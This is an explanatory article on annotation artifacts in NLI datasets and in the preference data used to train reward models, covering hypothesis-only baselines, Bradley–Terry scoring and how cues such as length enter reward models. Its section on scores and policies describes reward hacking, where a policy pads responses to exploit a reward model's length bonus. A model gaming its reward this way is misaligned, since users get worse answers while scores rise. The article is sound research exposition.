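# Annotation artifacts in preference data and reward models

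## What are annotation artifacts, preference labels and reward models?

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people produced the labels, and that predicts the label without the reasoning the task's designers intended. Programs that classify or score text usually learn from examples that people have labelled under an annotation protocol, which includes the instructions, interface, worked examples, pay and recruitment. Any of these can introduce artifacts. If workers who must write false sentences mostly do it by adding the word "not", a program can identify many of the false sentences by looking for "not", without understanding them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

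Preference labels are a different kind of annotation, in which a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and developers use the scores to train chatbots and other language models. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the label is "neutral".

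Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 such pairs with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example. The premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the hypotheses were:

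- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The third label holds only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Without that assumption, the pets on the couch could be different animals, and the label would be neutral. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions partly because a caption ties both sentences to one scene.

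The label applies to the pair of sentences, not to either one alone. "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise about the dogs, but it does not follow from "A cat is asleep on a kitchen chair". Someone who sees only the hypothesis should therefore have little basis for guessing the label. Each worker wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, so blind guessing is right about a third of the time, but Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple program given only the hypothesis could do far better. NLI data of this sort are elicited, meaning that the worker starts from a label and writes text to fit it.

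### Preference pairs

To create preference data, raters judge existing responses rather than write their own. Someone writes a prompt, and a language model, usually the one in training or a closely related one, generates two responses. A rater reads both and picks one. The result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One response might be a single sentence about the heart, muscles and stress, while another might give much the same benefits in a numbered list. The rater clicks on one of the responses, and that choice is recorded as the label.

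Developers build preference data in different ways. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales on which raters mark how much better one response is, some with five points and a tie in the middle, others with eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. They can also create pairs without having a rater compare the two responses. For example, they can have each response scored from 1 to 5 and then match the best with a lower-scoring one or, in mathematics, match a correct solution with an incorrect one. The rater may also be an AI model.

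Lambert points out that "chosen" is a relative term. It means that a response is better than the alternative, but not necessarily correct. If both responses give the wrong date for a battle, one of them still becomes the chosen response.

A second reader can check an NLI label against the two sentences and will usually agree with it, but a preference label is a judgment that somebody made under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, since two reasonable raters may disagree. There is often no known correct answer, which makes it harder to say that a rater relied on the wrong thing.

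### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). Raters supply only choices, never such numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the gap between the scores widens.

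Training adjusts the reward model so that the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. For one preference pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the first response 73% of the time. If the rater picks the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the rater picks the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same predictions, because only the difference matters.

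*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this a local approximation. The score represents whatever the raters based their judgments on, for the kinds of responses they happened to see. Using it doesn't require assuming that human values can be reduced to one number.

Artifacts can enter a reward model through the score it learns to assign. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts, q(x, y) + a(y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The first part measures how well the response serves the prompt. The second depends only on features of the response, such as its length, bold type or a cheerful opening phrase. Training subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a term that depended only on the prompt would cancel, but a(y) does not. If a(y) helps predict the raters' choices, it lowers the loss, and training will tend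 to keep it.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes quality that depends on the prompt from artifacts that do not. In its hypothetical example, 80% of the winning responses are the longer ones, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. We can calculate the resulting bonus for length if every pair contains one long and one short response and the model's only input is whether a response is long or short. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.8, where the gap is the long response's score minus the short one's. The long response therefore scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher. Without using the prompt, this model has an average loss of about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that guesses.

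### From scores to a policy

The language model that developers train with these scores is called the policy. It receives a prompt and produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. Most versions also subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises, on average,

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference model)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output distribution has drifted from that of the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score.

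Either way, a small error in the score can grow. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every extra sentence, regardless of content. In the training pairs, the two responses differ by only a sentence or two, while real differences in quality change the score by a point or more, so the error changes the ranking only when the responses are close in quality. But the policy can write responses unlike those in the training pairs. By adding twenty sentences it gains two points, which may well be more than it could gain by improving the content. A penalty on drift limits this, but the reward model still favors longer responses.

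Lambert calls the result over-optimisation, meaning that past some point the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. He ties it to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Researchers also use the term reward hacking, which *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) defines as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward until performance on the true reward is poor.

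If the raters leaned towards longer answers, a reward model that learned this bias will still score well on new pairs from the same raters, because those pairs contain the same bias. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

### When is a cue spurious?

A cue is any feature of the text that helps to predict the label, and it is spurious if it isn't part of what the label should measure. The term "spurious cue" overlaps with "artifact", which refers to a regularity that comes from the annotation protocol. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines restaurant reviewers who happen to like pizza, so that the word "pizza" predicts a positive verdict in their reviews. The word is a spurious cue but not an artifact, because the pattern doesn't come from an annotation protocol.

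The definition is awkward because somebody has to decide "what the label should measure". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. In the others, a correlation counted as spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not something a human would use, or did harm. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself.

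For example, if raters tend to choose the longer response, there are at least three possible reasons, and they should be judged differently.

Length may be a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues give a ten-word answer to the exercise question and a padded version of about forty words, in which stronger muscles become "muscular fortification through resistance training". A rater who skims may take the second for the more expert answer. (Even this padding is not pure. It mentions jogging and thirty minutes a day, which some readers would count as information.)

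Length may instead be a sign of completeness. Instructions for resetting a router are longer when they include the last step, and a rater who wants a working router will choose them for that step, not for their length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes completeness from padding by comparing an answer with an inflated version and with a truncated version. A judge that prefers only length picks the longer text both times, while a judge of quality picks the complete answer over the truncated one and has no reason to favour the inflated one.

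Or people may want longer answers. A student who asks for a detailed explanation is more or less asking for a long one. Lambert thinks that average users often like longer answers, but he adds that such answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are judging quickly. Those people may again be using length as a shortcut.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose the strictest standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" in a film review should not count as evidence that the review is positive, since the word can appear in sarcasm or after a negation. Applied to preference data, this standard would require the longer response to win exactly half the time, and a dataset full of complete answers beating incomplete ones would fail. But Gardner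 and colleagues are concerned with testing whether a machine understands language, and they grant that a system built to sort real reviews does well to use "amazing".

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) divides spurious features more finely. Some are irrelevant, such as the director's name in a film review, which can be changed without changing the verdict. Others are necessary but not sufficient. Removing "not" from a sentence may flip its meaning, so a model has to use the word but should not rely on it alone. Length looks irrelevant in the padded answer about exercise and closer to necessary when the user has asked for detail.

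The most useful test for reward models is probably the causal one, which Eisenstein also discusses. It checks whether the right label would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed fixed. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be, because the moon drives both, but altering the tide would not alter the light. The tide is good enough for forecasting the light, but a policy changes the text, and it can add length without adding the completeness that used to come with it. A cue that predicted the raters' choices fairly well can therefore become a bad guide once a policy starts to act on it. Fein and colleagues set their standard for length accordingly. The reward may vary with length in general, but length should make no difference to it when the correctness of the answer is held fixed.

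Even the causal test needs someone to say what the right label is, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge of the task. The questions for preference data are therefore whether the pairwise labels used to train reward models contain artifacts, as NLI labels did, and which cues raters and rating tasks introduce. For each cue, the further questions are how to find it and whether it misleads the reward model or reflects something people want.

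## What did the NLI datasets show?

In 2018 three research groups trained NLI classifiers on the hypotheses alone, and all three did far better than chance. A similar result had appeared a year earlier in the Story Cloze task, in which a program reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Schwartz and colleagues got the best result at the time with a simple classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings, as Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) recount in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

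A partial-input baseline is a model trained with part of the input missing. In NLI the missing part is usually the premise, and in preference data it is the prompt. Researchers compare the model's score with the score from always answering with the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues ran this test on two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, the Stanford corpus, from photo captions. MultiNLI used much the same procedure, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres. The classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as an unordered collection of single words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3% right. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% on test data from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on data from other genres, compared with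 about 35% for the most common label.

Some of the classifier's correct answers are lucky guesses. If it could identify the correct label for a share k of SNLI's hypotheses and guessed at random among the three labels on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.67, so k is about one half. That is still a large share for a classifier that receives no premise and uses almost no grammar.

### Where the cues came from

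To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. An uninformative word has a PMI of zero. If a word occurs only in contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, its PMI is log 3, or about 1.10.

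A word that occurs only once will always look perfectly predictive, so they added 100 to each word's count under each label before computing PMI. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions. With 100 extra uses under each label, contradictions account for 1,884 of 2,084 uses, and the PMI is still about 1.00. A phrase with only five uses, all in contradictions, would have 105 of 305 after the same adjustment, and its PMI would be only 0.03.

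The words at the top of the list suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. The quickest way to write something definitely true is to make the premise vaguer, so entailed hypotheses contained "animal" where the premise had a dog and "instrument" where it had a guitar. For a neutral hypothesis, workers added something the premise left open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a motive. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does it to help provide for her family. Contradictions often contained "no" or "nobody". They also contained "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity shown in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos were of dogs.

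The workers used many shortcuts, and the classifier combined the cues they left. No single word accounted for most of the classifier's accuracy. Even the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions.

The length of a hypothesis was also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

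Some of these habits may have started with the instructions. In the worked example about two running dogs, the entailed sentence calls the dogs "animals", places them "outdoors" and omits their number, while the neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. For SNLI, the only evidence is the resemblance between the example and what the workers wrote, but experiments on other tasks support the idea. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language benchmarks, mostly question answering and none of them NLI. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one wording pattern, and about 60% of what the workers then wrote followed it. In one set of questions about how long events last, all the instruction examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers'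 questions. For two of the benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues compared questions from workers who had examples with questions from workers who had none, and the dominant pattern was much rarer without examples.

### Ten datasets compared

SNLI and MultiNLI are both elicited, meaning that people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, so they can't show whether artifacts arise only in data made this way. Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets, which they grouped by construction method. Besides elicited datasets, they tested judged datasets, in which people labelled existing pairs, and recast datasets, which programs had converted from other language tasks with little human involvement.

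| Dataset | Protocol | Pairs | Commonest label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.28 | 69.00 | 34.72 |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.45 | 55.52 | 20.07 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.04 | 66.56 | 6.52 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.26 | 62.61 | 5.35 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 |
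| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.44 | 86.57 | 21.13 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.48 | 61.11 | 3.63 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 |

(Sizes are approximate, and the MultiNLI figures are for its matched development set.)

Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by construction method, since the judged datasets split three to two and one recast dataset, SPR, had a larger gain than MultiNLI. They did not conclude that elicitation causes artifacts and judging mostly avoids them. The room for improvement also varies between datasets. For example, the most common label covers 85% of ADD-1, so no classifier could gain more than 15 points there.

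Dataset size may also matter. The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the network may have had too little data to learn from. Results on SICK give this explanation some support. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and on MultiNLI and tested them on SICK. The models scored AUCs of 0.63 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SICK's hypotheses therefore contain some information about the label, although a model trained on SICK itself showed no gain. On JOCI the same two models scored 0.51 and 0.46, so the SNLI cues were useless there and the MultiNLI cues slightly misleading.

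Poliak and colleagues also examined why the recast datasets had gains even though nobody had written those hypotheses to fit a label. In FN+ the reason seems to be grammar, an artifact of the procedure that generated the hypotheses. A program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

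SPR is different because its hypotheses state properties of the people and things in a sentence, such as whether they were sentient. "Experts were sentient" is true under almost any premise, and "The campaign was sentient" is false under almost any. The classifier could get these right from what it had learned about experts and campaigns, and a language system ought to have that kind of knowledge. A high partial-input score shows that the label is predictable without the missing part, but someone still has to look at the examples to find out whether the reason is a spurious cue.

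### Do models with the full input rely on the cues?

A hypothesis-only classifier can only use cues in the hypothesis, but a model that is also given the premise might not rely on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. They then trained three leading NLI models in the ordinary way, with premises. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

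"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap in accuracy supports this, but DIIN still scored 72.7% on examples selected because the hypothesis-only classifier got them wrong, so DIIN must have been using the premise a good deal.

Larger pretrained models narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a stricter hard set, in which every give-away phrase in the hypothesis suggests a wrong label. For example, the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat" is labeled entailment, but "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral. InferSent, an older model, scored 97.2% on the corresponding easy set and 58.9% on the hard one. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

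A more direct test is to change the premise and keep the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this by hand in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox through a green field, and the new one has her riding it across the Sahara, so the hypothesis goes from false to true. RoBERTa predicted the new label in most cases, with an average accuracy of 73% across the 300 edited SNLI examples. Its accuracy ranged from 90% when a contradiction became an entailment to 42% when a neutral example became one.

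The title of that paper is slightly too optimistic. The same model scored 91% on ordinary SNLI examples, 18 points higher than on the edited ones. Part of the drop may be because the edited examples are harder or less clear, since two people labelling them did not always agree. But Román Jaimes later found a similar drop with a different model and premises that a language model had edited. That classifier scored 89.4% on SNLI, but on pairs built around the strongest give-away phrases, it got both the original and the edited version right only 63.5% of the time.

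Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which should nearly always make the pair neutral, and counted how often a model gave up its earlier verdict of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. Models trained on RTE, an older NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, did so at least 97% of the time. (SNLI could not take part. Its captions are so alike that a random premise often seems to describe the same man or woman, and the new pair was truly neutral in only 70% of the cases that they checked.)

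Elazar and colleagues also found reading-comprehension datasets on which partial-input baselines did very well but full models still responded to the whole input, so a high baseline doesn't show that a full model ignores part of its input. Changing the training data can also reduce a model's reliance on partial input. When they added randomly mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the MultiNLI training data, one model's score on the swap test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the swap test is easy to pass, because a model only has to check whether the two sentences share words.

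### Why deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem

Gururangan and colleagues explain that removing easy examples to stop a model from learning cues can create new artifacts. For example, in the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, 84% of hypotheses containing "no" were contradictions. Deleting those contradictions would leave only entailed or neutral hypotheses with "no", making the word perfect evidence that a hypothesis is *not* a contradiction and therefore a stronger artifact than before.

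Models also need easy examples, which contain useful information such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The individual examples are fine, but some cues appear more often with one label than with others. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing cues across the labels instead of removing the easy examples.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for cues in the hypothesis by weighting the training examples. Each example's weight is proportional to 1/P(y | h), where P(y | h) is the probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to the correct label y for the hypothesis h. If the cues favor the correct label and the probability is 0.9, the weight is about 1.1. If they favor another label and the probability is 0.1, the weight is 10. Small errors in small probabilities produce large errors in the weights, and this method can also overcorrect. With very little smoothing of the weights,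 a hypothesis-only model trained on reweighted MultiNLI scored an AUC of 0.42 on MultiNLI's own matched data, below the chance level of 0.5, so the cues now pointed slightly toward the wrong labels.

More smoothing brought the AUC back to about 0.49, but the ordinary model's accuracy on the same data fell from 76.2% to 66.7%. Its accuracy on JOCI, where the MultiNLI cues had been misleading, rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. Whether the extra smoothing is worthwhile depends on which dataset better resembles the eventual use.

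### What a low score leaves open

A dataset can contain easy shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline fails on it, though researchers have often reported such failures as a good sign. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building datasets that models can solve with trivial shortcuts but on which partial-input baselines fail.

One of their constructions adds a meaningless code word to each sentence. The premise gets A, C or E and the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination gives the label:

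| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither half alone helps predict the label. A model given both halves can determine the label from the pair of code words alone.

Real data have milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise word "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras. Any model that sees the whole premise can use this regularity, though few people would call it inference, and hypothesis-only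 tests cannot detect it.

Dataset builders still report hypothesis-only tests. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and presents them as evidence of robustness against simple artifacts. The claim is rightly limited to simple artifacts, and a score below chance isn't especially reassuring, because a model that gives almost every hypothesis the same label will also score below a third when F1 is averaged over three labels.

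### Language models as writers

Developers now often have language models write data that crowd workers used to write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the original SNLI instructions and a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the models' hypotheses. The classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, was 96% accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human hypotheses for the same premises.

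Repetition explains this, not bad labels. When they checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But GPT-4 often reused the same wording. When asked to contradict a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it put them in a swimming pool, and it used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that a classifier using only ten words as features exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the model-written datasets. On SNLI, a ten-word classifier was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

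Models and people took some of the same shortcuts when writing hypotheses. A classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other human ones. Several give-away words, including "There", "Someone" and "couch", came from the worked example in the prompt, as one would expect if priming affects models too.

These outputs were unfiltered, and a more careful procedure can do much better. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write new pairs modelled on difficult MultiNLI examples, and used a program to discard those that were too easy for an existing model. Crowd workers then labelled the pairs and could make small revisions, but they revised only 3.5% of the final examples. The resulting 107,885 pairs had fewer of the known spurious correlations than MultiNLI. Elazar and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat the most common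 label by 7.4 points on WANLI, compared with 26 on MultiNLI. A language model wrote the text in both projects, but people chose WANLI's labels after the text was written, so in that respect it is judged data. The filter may have contributed as much to the improvement as the human labelling, and no comparison so far separates their effects.

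## Can artifacts arise when raters choose between texts instead of writing them?

The argument against such artifacts is that SNLI's give-away words came from the workers who wrote its hypotheses, and a rater choosing between two finished answers can't add words to them. The judged NLI datasets give this argument some support, since their hypotheses revealed much less about the label than SNLI's did.

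But a cue only needs a feature and a label that tend to go together, and there are other ways for that to happen. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, treat a preference dataset as a sample from a product of three distributions:

P(prompt) · P(responses A and B | prompt) · P(label | prompt, responses A and B)

A cue can enter through any of the three.

Raters introduce cues through their own tastes and the guidelines they follow. When collecting NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged people reviewing code to say whether it had enough comments. If raters choose between programs under a similar guideline, comments will help predict their choices. This may be what the developer wants, but the reward model could also learn to reward comments that explain nothing.

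The choice of responses matters because raters can only express preferences about ways in which the responses differ. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses are sampled independently from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. A reward model could easily learn something about refusals from PRISM but would have much less chance to do so from Community Alignment, whatever the raters in either project thought of refusals.

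Responses generated by language models can also contain stock phrases that no worker put there. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, reports that early training data, most of it model-generated, had too many emojis and exclamation marks and overused phrases such as "I apologize". Such patterns become cues if they appear more often in either the chosen or the rejected responses.

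Prompts are the least obvious source of artifacts, because both responses in a pair share the same prompt. But the mix of prompts in a dataset affects which features correlate with quality. If most prompts ask for detailed explanations, longer answers will usually be better, and a reward model may learn to prefer them. Its scores will then be unreliable for users who want a one-line answer.

### Preference data that people write or edit

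Raters also sometimes write, contrary to what the argument against transfer assumes. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared two responses and, for some prompts, improved the winner by editing it or by prompting the model with feedback to revise it. The reward model then trained on the ranking edited > chosen > rejected. An annotator who edits a response starts from a label ("better than the winner") and produces text to fit it, much as SNLI's workers did. If annotators tend to add a closing summary, such summaries will keep appearing in the top-ranked responses.

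In HelpSteer3, some annotators wrote feedback on responses, and others edited the responses to follow it. Editing increased the average length of code responses from 2,244 characters to 3,026 (35%), but changed the average length of other kinds of response by less than 100 characters. Wang and colleagues think the editors of code probably added comments and explanations, or handled cases that the original had missed, such as running on Windows as well as Unix. The reviewers' guideline about comments may also have contributed. The edits served as examples for training an editing model, but turning them into preference pairs under Llama 3's rule would produce code data in which the winner is usually longer.

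HelpSteer3 includes some preference pairs made from edits. Each pair matches a good edit with an unsatisfactory one, which is either an unchanged copy of the original response or a "bad edit", where the editor ignored the feedback and changed whatever seemed to need changing. Bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting text is easier than writing it. The resulting length cue is weak, since the gap of 155 characters is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes in either group. But it is an annotation artifact in the original sense, because it comes from the effort the task required.

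Developers can also do without raters. They take a demonstration, meaning an answer from an expert or a stronger model, as the chosen response, and a sample from the model in training as the rejected one. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, warn that a reward model can then succeed by recognising who wrote the text, perhaps from its verbs or its format, without learning much about quality. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations and use its new outputs as the chosen responses, so that both sides come from closely related models. When they used reward models to pick the best of several outputs, the one trained this way did better than two that had demonstrations on the chosen side. This fits their explanation, though much of the scoring came from other public reward models, which may have preferences about format too. (The demonstrations came from GPT-4,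 so no human wrote those either.)

A newer method from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) still rewards resemblance to expert demonstrations, but it compares texts only through features the practitioner selects. In principle, the practitioner can leave out features that merely identify the writer.

A reward model can also learn to recognise the source of a response in ordinary preference data. Sun and van der Schaar draw a contrast here, saying that both responses in such data come from the same language model, but Llama 3's annotators compared responses from two different models, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a related dataset in which raters only choose, drew on 17.

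### Patterns from selection alone

Gardner and colleagues give a more general reason to expect artifacts even when nobody writes or changes any text. In what they call a competency problem, all labels are equally likely given any single feature, so with two labels each has a 50% chance. They model human bias as a person drawing examples from a perfectly balanced collection and discarding some of them. If an example has a certain feature and the label 0, the person discards it with probability r and draws again.

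Among examples with the feature, half have label 1, and all of those survive. The other half have label 0, and only a share 1 − r of them survives. In the finished dataset, therefore,

P(label 1 | feature) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 1 when the person discards every such example.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. It leaves the bias where it was and makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test,

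z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of examples with the feature and p is the share of them with label 1. If r is only 0.1, p will be about 0.526. With 100 examples z is about 0.5, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it is about 5.3, which could not. When they ran a three-label version of the test on SNLI, the words with the strongest evidence of a link to "neutral" were "for" and "to". These are very common words with a slight tilt toward one label, quite unlike "nobody". A mild leaning shared by many raters would probably leave patterns of this kind, too slight to notice in any one pair.

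Gardner and colleagues don't offer this as a theory of how people think. Preference raters don't usually discard pairs, but misjudging them has a similar effect. If the longer response is better in exactly half the pairs, and raters wrongly pick it in a tenth of the others, they choose it 55% of the time.

According to Gardner and colleagues, individual quirks tend to cancel out when there are more raters, but biases that raters share remain, whether they come from society, common word use or the same instructions.

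Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, arrive at much the same limit. They ask when an algorithm could separate the wanted factors from the spurious ones without a list of the spurious ones. They prove that it can, if the raters are varied enough and some technical assumptions hold, including that each rater's score is a weighted sum of hidden factors. Two further conditions matter more here:

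- Every rater responds to all the wanted factors.
- No spurious factor influences every rater.

The wanted factors are then the ones all raters share. If one rater goes by accuracy, clarity and length, and another by accuracy, clarity and politeness, the method keeps accuracy and clarity. If both also like bold type, it keeps bold type too. It would drop accuracy if one rater never checked facts.

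Researchers often clean preference data by discarding judgments that disagree with the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, collected three to five judgments for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. This removes careless or eccentric judgments but keeps any bias that most raters share, and it makes the labels look more reliable.

### When the cue and the quality go together

A cue can appear even if the raters have no bad habits. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt is X, the two responses are Y₁ and Y₂, and the label is C. Between them are two summaries of the pair:

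- S, the contextual signal, depends on the prompt and both responses. It measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt.
- A, the artifact, depends only on the two responses. It covers length, bold type, stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" and so on.

Raters respond to quality (S), so an arrow runs from S to their choice (C). Liu and colleagues ask whether another arrow runs from artifacts (A) to C, and they prove that ordinary preference data isn't always enough to tell.

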